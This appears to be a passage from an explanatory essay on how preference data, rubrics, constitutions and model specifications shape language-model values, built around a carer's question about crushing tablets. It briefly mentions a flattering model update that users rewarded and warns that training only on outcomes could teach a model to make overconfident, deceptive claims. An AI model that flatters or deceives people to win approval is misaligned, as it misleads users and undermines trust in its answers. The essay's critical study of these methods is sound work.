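Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information, but the methods also differed in how much data they used. Raters agreed completely on only about 15% of answers, so the method that required full agreement had very little to train on. The fairer comparison is between averaging and majority voting, which both reduce an answer's ratings to a single rating. Averaging did about 45% better, probably because one person's strong objection still moves an average when the other two outvote it.

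Training on the five-point rating scale reduced toxicity 22% more than training on a two-point version. The two-point version also had less data, because it left out neutral ratings.

Training on toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced toxicity less than training on toxicity alone (by 0.159 compared with 0.243), and it didn't improve emotional awareness significantly more than training on either aim alone. With the same combined data, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, had much smaller effects than DPO.

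Ali and colleagues present their work as a first step towards balancing the judgments of experts and users, and argue that expertise should serve democratic inclusion instead of replacing it. But they didn't train any model on experts' judgments, so their experiments can't show what balance would work. They also measured whether answers became less toxic, not whether each group was happier with a model trained on its own ratings.

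For the daughter's question, the separate scales may be more useful than the wider recruitment. A rater could mark the brisk guide to crushing tablets as helpful but insensitive, which they couldn't do by only choosing between two answers. In the study, people rated 21% of the answers they found emotionally aware as toxic. But the researchers chose the scales, and none of them measures an answer's effect on people outside the conversation.

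### Asking people for their reasons

OpenAI has tried letting participants write the criteria themselves. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that records both which answer people preferred and what they wanted an answer to do. This addresses the problem that annotators can choose the same answer for different reasons.

The method has five steps:

1. A model writes requests on which people's values are likely to differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. It then writes answers from several points of view, and the researchers pick four at random.
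2. Participants rank the four answers. About 1,000 people from 19 countries took part, and each judged up to 20 requests.
3. Participants rate six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They can also write and rate their own, which other participants don't see.
4. Language models remove criteria that are unclear, irrelevant or contradictory. This left about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.
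5. The researchers publish the full list and a "core" version. For the core version, language models merge similar criteria and select up to four that are popular and compatible, with some human review.

With the full list, an answer's score is

score = (sum of m · n^(1/4) over the criteria the answer meets) / (highest sum that any answer could reach)

Here m is a criterion's average rating and n is the number of people who rated it. The core score is the share of criteria that the answer meets.

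Suppose sixteen people give "offers practical help" an average of 5 for the daughter's request. Its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. One participant writes "asks why the mother refuses" and rates it 9, so its weight is 9. Sixteen people give "lectures the daughter" an average of −4, so its weight is −8. The highest possible sum is 10 + 9 = 19. The brisk guide scores 10/19, or 53%, and an answer that also asks about the mother's reasons scores 100%. If that answer adds a lecture, its score falls to 58%.

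In this scheme, one person who cares a great deal can count for nearly as much as sixteen who care moderately. This partly addresses the Pell Grant problem, where comparisons did not show how much was at stake for poorer students. It also gives more influence to anyone who rates everything at the extremes.

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues showed new answers to 140 of the requests to 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one slightly more than 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, ordering about 75% of the pairs correctly. The short core version did as well as the full list.

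This is a modest success. One of the three answers in each test was a rewrite meant to meet the criteria, so the test partly measured whether people like answers written to other people's specifications. The researchers included another rewrite aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity, which makes it less likely that people were just choosing the more polished text. But adding material to meet a criterion can make an answer longer, and the researchers don't report a separate check for the effect of length.

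One of their examples shows how a rubric can go wrong. A parent asks for help talking to a child "about our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion requires the model to stay neutral and avoid expressing personal opinions, while another requires it to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The core criteria are supposed to be compatible, but it is hard to meet both of these. GPT-5's chat version still received credit for both in the published scores. Its answer urges kindness and leaves a blank for the family's beliefs, but it never says that the relationships are equally legitimate.

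The parent might also hold conservative beliefs. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants, so a religious family could find that high-scoring answers suit people with different beliefs. The full list preserves more of the disagreement. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, it includes both a request to leave out religious commentary and a request to explain the Islamic context.

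Written criteria may not be people's actual reasons either. Participants ranked the answers before they saw or wrote any criteria, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares the reasons people and models give for moral judgments, cautiously calls a model's stated reasons "expressed moral grounds". People can inspect and dispute stated reasons even when nobody knows whether they caused the judgment.

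Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria only to score answers, not to train a model. They warn that training on them could produce long, checklist-like answers that meet each criterion superficially. For example, an answer to the daughter might mention her mother's wishes in one sentence and then explain how to ignore them.

### How written principles become training data

A constitution or model specification states principles for all requests, whereas a rubric covers only one. Developers use language models to turn those principles into training data. Anthropic described an early version of this method in its 2022 paper on constitutional AI. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. SFT then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to a principle, and its choices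 replace human judgments of harmlessness in the preference data.

The 2022 principles were mostly short instructions for choosing between answers. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 is far longer, and much of it explains the reasons behind its guidance. Anthropic says its Claude models use the constitution to write training conversations and responses, and to rank possible responses.

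Two of its ideas apply to the daughter's question. It says Claude should consider the interests of people outside the conversation, which would include her mother. It also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be the best policy for all of them. Most people who ask about crushing tablets for a parent with dementia are probably carers, and a poisoner would learn little from advice to see a pharmacist. Few annotators comparing two answers would think about the request this way unless asked to.

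OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The principles in its February 2025 version included "Be empathetic", "Express uncertainty" and "Avoid overstepping", according to Hitzig and colleagues. OpenAI's 2024 paper on deliberative alignment describes a way of training a reasoning model on written safety policies:

1. The model receives a request together with the relevant policy, and reasons about the policy before it answers.
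2. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developer keeps the good ones.
3. SFT trains the model on the reasoning and the answers, but with the policy removed from the request. The model therefore has to learn the policy's content instead of reading it each time.
4. In reinforcement learning, the judge model uses the policy to score new answers, and these scores serve as the reward.

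OpenAI reported that its o1 model, trained this way, resisted attempts to get around its safety training better than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests. The models differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy. Still, the method addresses one gap in ordinary safety examples, because developers can specify in a policy which facts would change the answer.

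Principles still have to be weighed against each other. "Be empathetic" might lead a model to give an exhausted daughter the help she asked for, while "Avoid overstepping" might discourage it from bringing up her mother's consent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubted in 2024 that models could learn to reason reliably about such questions by criticising their own answers. They suggested using formal systems for reasoning about duties and arguments to check the results or generate consistent training examples. Models have improved a lot since then, but developers still need a way to tell a well-reasoned answer from one that only cites the right principle.

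### What public consultation has changed

Companies have asked the public to help write these texts. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers wrote a constitution from the proposals that had enough support across groups with different opinions. It overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own constitution, and put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

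Anthropic trained one model on each text. In a 2024 paper, the researchers reported that the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test. Although the two texts differed considerably in wording, the models performed about equally well on language and mathematics and had similar political leanings.

The project had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one of the project's principles, which encourages respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The mother could benefit from that, because it is easy to talk about people with dementia as if they had no say. But selecting principles for agreement also removes the ones that divide people, and a rule about deceiving a parent for her own good might well be one of them.

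OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment study used the rankings that CoVal was later built from. The company compared participants' views with its Model Spec and reported that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, it changed some passages of the Spec and declined to change others. For instance, it kept its limits on tailoring political content to particular audiences because of the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion.

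That may well have been the right decision, but it shows that the participants, in Coyne's terms, supplied evidence about public opinion and had no authority over the result. A company can learn a lot from such a consultation, but it shouldn't describe the outcome as the public's choice.

### The author and the judge

The main benefit of publishing a specification is that outsiders can argue with it. A carers' organisation could notice that it doesn't cover people who lack the capacity to consent, ask for a change, and then test whether the model behaves as specified.

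A written text also makes it easier for a small group to set the values for everyone. Ali and colleagues object that constitutional AI bypasses disagreement by fixing principles in advance. Annotators who choose between real answers are more likely to surprise the developer than a model that applies the developer's text, and replacing them removes one way for people to contest the developer's values.

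The model that applies the constitution may have its own leanings, like those Christian and colleagues found in reward models. Two models could apply the same sentence about autonomy and family differently. Reading the constitution wouldn't reveal the problem, because no sentence in it would be wrong.

Developers can check for this by having people judge a sample of the same cases, especially those where two principles conflict. If a dementia nurse and the judge model often disagree about requests like the daughter's, either the text is too vague or the model is applying it badly. Publishing those disagreements along with the text would be much more useful than publishing the text alone.

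### The norms of a role

Each of these repairs still relies on someone's judgment of what a good answer is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers have misdescribed these judgments. When annotators decide which answer is more helpful or less harmful, they are usually applying a standard, not reporting what they personally want. Their choices are evidence about that standard, so training should target the standard itself.

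For a general chatbot, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and doesn't carry preferences over from one situation to another without good reason. It leaves hard choices to the person while helping her understand them, and respects the values behind her requests without manipulating them. It also respects the values of other people.

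This handles the daughter's case better than a reward fitted to her preferences. Her mother's wishes matter because considering other people is part of assisting well, even if the daughter never gives feedback saying so. If she is torn between honesty and her mother's health, the assistant can explain the medical risk, ask what her mother has said, and leave the decision with those entitled to make it, without having to calculate which option scores higher.

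Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or checking homework, where people can usually say how they would trade quality against cost. They object to using them for an assistant that works across a person's whole life. People's preferences change as they learn, and some adapt to bad circumstances. A carer who has had no help for years may stop wanting any, and an assistant that learned from her choices would stop suggesting it.

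They also criticise averaging as an ideal. The best-known argument for it is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that an AI system and all the people it serves follow the axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

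The sum could include the mother, whom the preference data leaves out. But the theorem gives no way to measure her utility or compare it with her daughter's, and it assumes that each person can rank every pair of options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that assumption and add that no company has an incentive to build a system that serves everyone impartially.

One proposal is to choose how to combine judgments according to the question. For example, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but copyright holders should arguably be able to veto that behavior. For judgments of harm, a developer could give priority to the people an answer affects most, who often also know more about the harm. By that reasoning, people with early dementia should help judge answers about covert medication.

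The strongest objection is that "a good assistant" is too vague a standard. A nurse, a solicitor and a loyal friend might each give the daughter different advice while trying to assist her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to settle the criteria collectively, and they favour standards that people with different interests could agree on. Until some institution does that, the company that trains the model will decide what the role requires. The training may not change much either, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that RLHF already teaches models the norms of a role. In practice, the difference would be in what developers ask annotators, whom they ask, and whether anyone can challenge the standard.

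### A floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, agree that matching preferences is the wrong aim, but they don't trust negotiation to replace it. If the negotiators accept bribery or falsehood, they may approve it even under a fair procedure. Kazeev and Phan therefore want limits that no amount of preference data can change.

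They describe the target as a constrained optimisation problem. The model should solve the user's problem as competently as possible while staying accurate, honest and lawful. These constraints rule out lying, however useful the lie would be. Refusing is always permitted, but it should be a last resort because it solves nothing. People's differing values can still shape the language, the tone and any trade-offs within these limits.

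Kazeev and Phan's best evidence is the difference between what people say they want and what they reward. For example, PRISM's participants often asked for truthfulness, yet users in OpenAI's tests liked the flattering GPT-4o update. Kazeev and Phan would measure accuracy with tests of knowledge and forecasting, and competence by results such as whether a treatment worked.

They also warn that their own proposal could teach a model to deceive if it learned only from results, since an overconfident claim about a medicine could persuade more patients to take it. They therefore make honesty a constraint. In the daughter's case, the model couldn't exaggerate the danger of a missed dose to frighten her into acting, even if that would protect her mother's health.

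But these constraints mainly govern what the model tells the daughter, and they don't settle whether she may deceive her mother. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines how to measure competence, and the daughter's goal is for her mother to take the tablets. The law may require a medical assessment before anyone hides medicine in food, but the rules differ between countries. Beyond the law, the question is one on which Kazeev and Phan allow different values, so their proposal doesn't answer it.

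The choice of floor is also open to dispute. Accuracy has fairly clear external tests, but a list that includes lawfulness and leaves out compassion reflects a judgment about what matters most. Kazeev and Phan defend lawfulness as the predictable and impartial application of rules, and say they don't mean that every existing statute is just. They also concede that absolute honesty would make a product unusable, so they would let a model help write a persuasive sales pitch as long as it doesn't invent a testimonial. In practice, they would hold models to a higher standard than the surrounding society does, and the developer would also have to decide how much higher.

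The broader claim that popular values often drive societies towards dysfunction and even collapse rests on contested readings of history. The case for honesty and accuracy doesn't depend on it. For example, a daughter who asks whether a tablet is safe to crush wants the true answer whether or not her society is at risk.

### Judging a machine and judging its makers

People who agree on the right standard for a person may want a different one for a machine. In earlier experiments on allocating scarce resources, people were more likely to say that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than to say that a human should. In some dilemmas where saving several people requires using one person as a means to that end, more people thought a robot should sacrifice that person than thought a human should.

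Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, didn't find such a difference in a simpler dilemma. They asked 1,002 US adults about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen. Participants who read the last version judged what engineers should program a robot to do.

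| Whose decision participants judged | Permissible | Should divert the train |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The results for the repairman and the robot were similar, and the small difference in the last column could easily be chance. Support fell when the description mentioned the engineers. The clearest difference was that 78.7% thought the robot should divert the train, while 65.3% thought the engineers should program it to do so. The differences between the repairman and the two versions that mention engineers are less certain, and those on whether the train should be diverted could be due to chance.

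Chen and Xie describe the shift as substantial, but about two thirds of participants still favoured diverting the train in the versions with engineers. The shift is large enough to matter to a developer, though it doesn't amount to a separate set of moral rules for machines.

The researchers offer two explanations. Programming turns one tragic decision into a rule for every future case, and people may be stricter about rules. People may also object to letting a machine make the decision at all. Among participants who judged the programmed robot, 12.4% gave reasons of this second kind, compared with 7.6% when the description didn't mention programmers. A language model sorted the written reasons, and the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

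This matters for preference data because annotators usually judge an answer as a single reply. Someone might think it fine for a neighbour to show the daughter how to crush a tablet, but object to a company training a chatbot to show everyone who asks. Annotators' instructions could therefore change which answer they prefer, even if their values stay the same.

A single dilemma about a train is weak evidence for that conclusion. All the participants were American, and they read that engineers had "programmed" the robot, which suggests explicit rules. People may be more lenient, or more worried, when a model's behaviour comes from training data that nobody fully controls. Even a reliable difference wouldn't show which judgment is correct. A stricter view of the engineers could reflect sensible caution about general rules, or just discomfort with machines, in which case acting on it would lead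 to three more deaths.

Chen and Xie leave the choice between these standards open, calling it a normative rather than a technical decision. A developer could at least ask annotators both what a decent person should tell the daughter and what a company should have its chatbot tell everyone who sends the same message. The second question is closer to what training determines.
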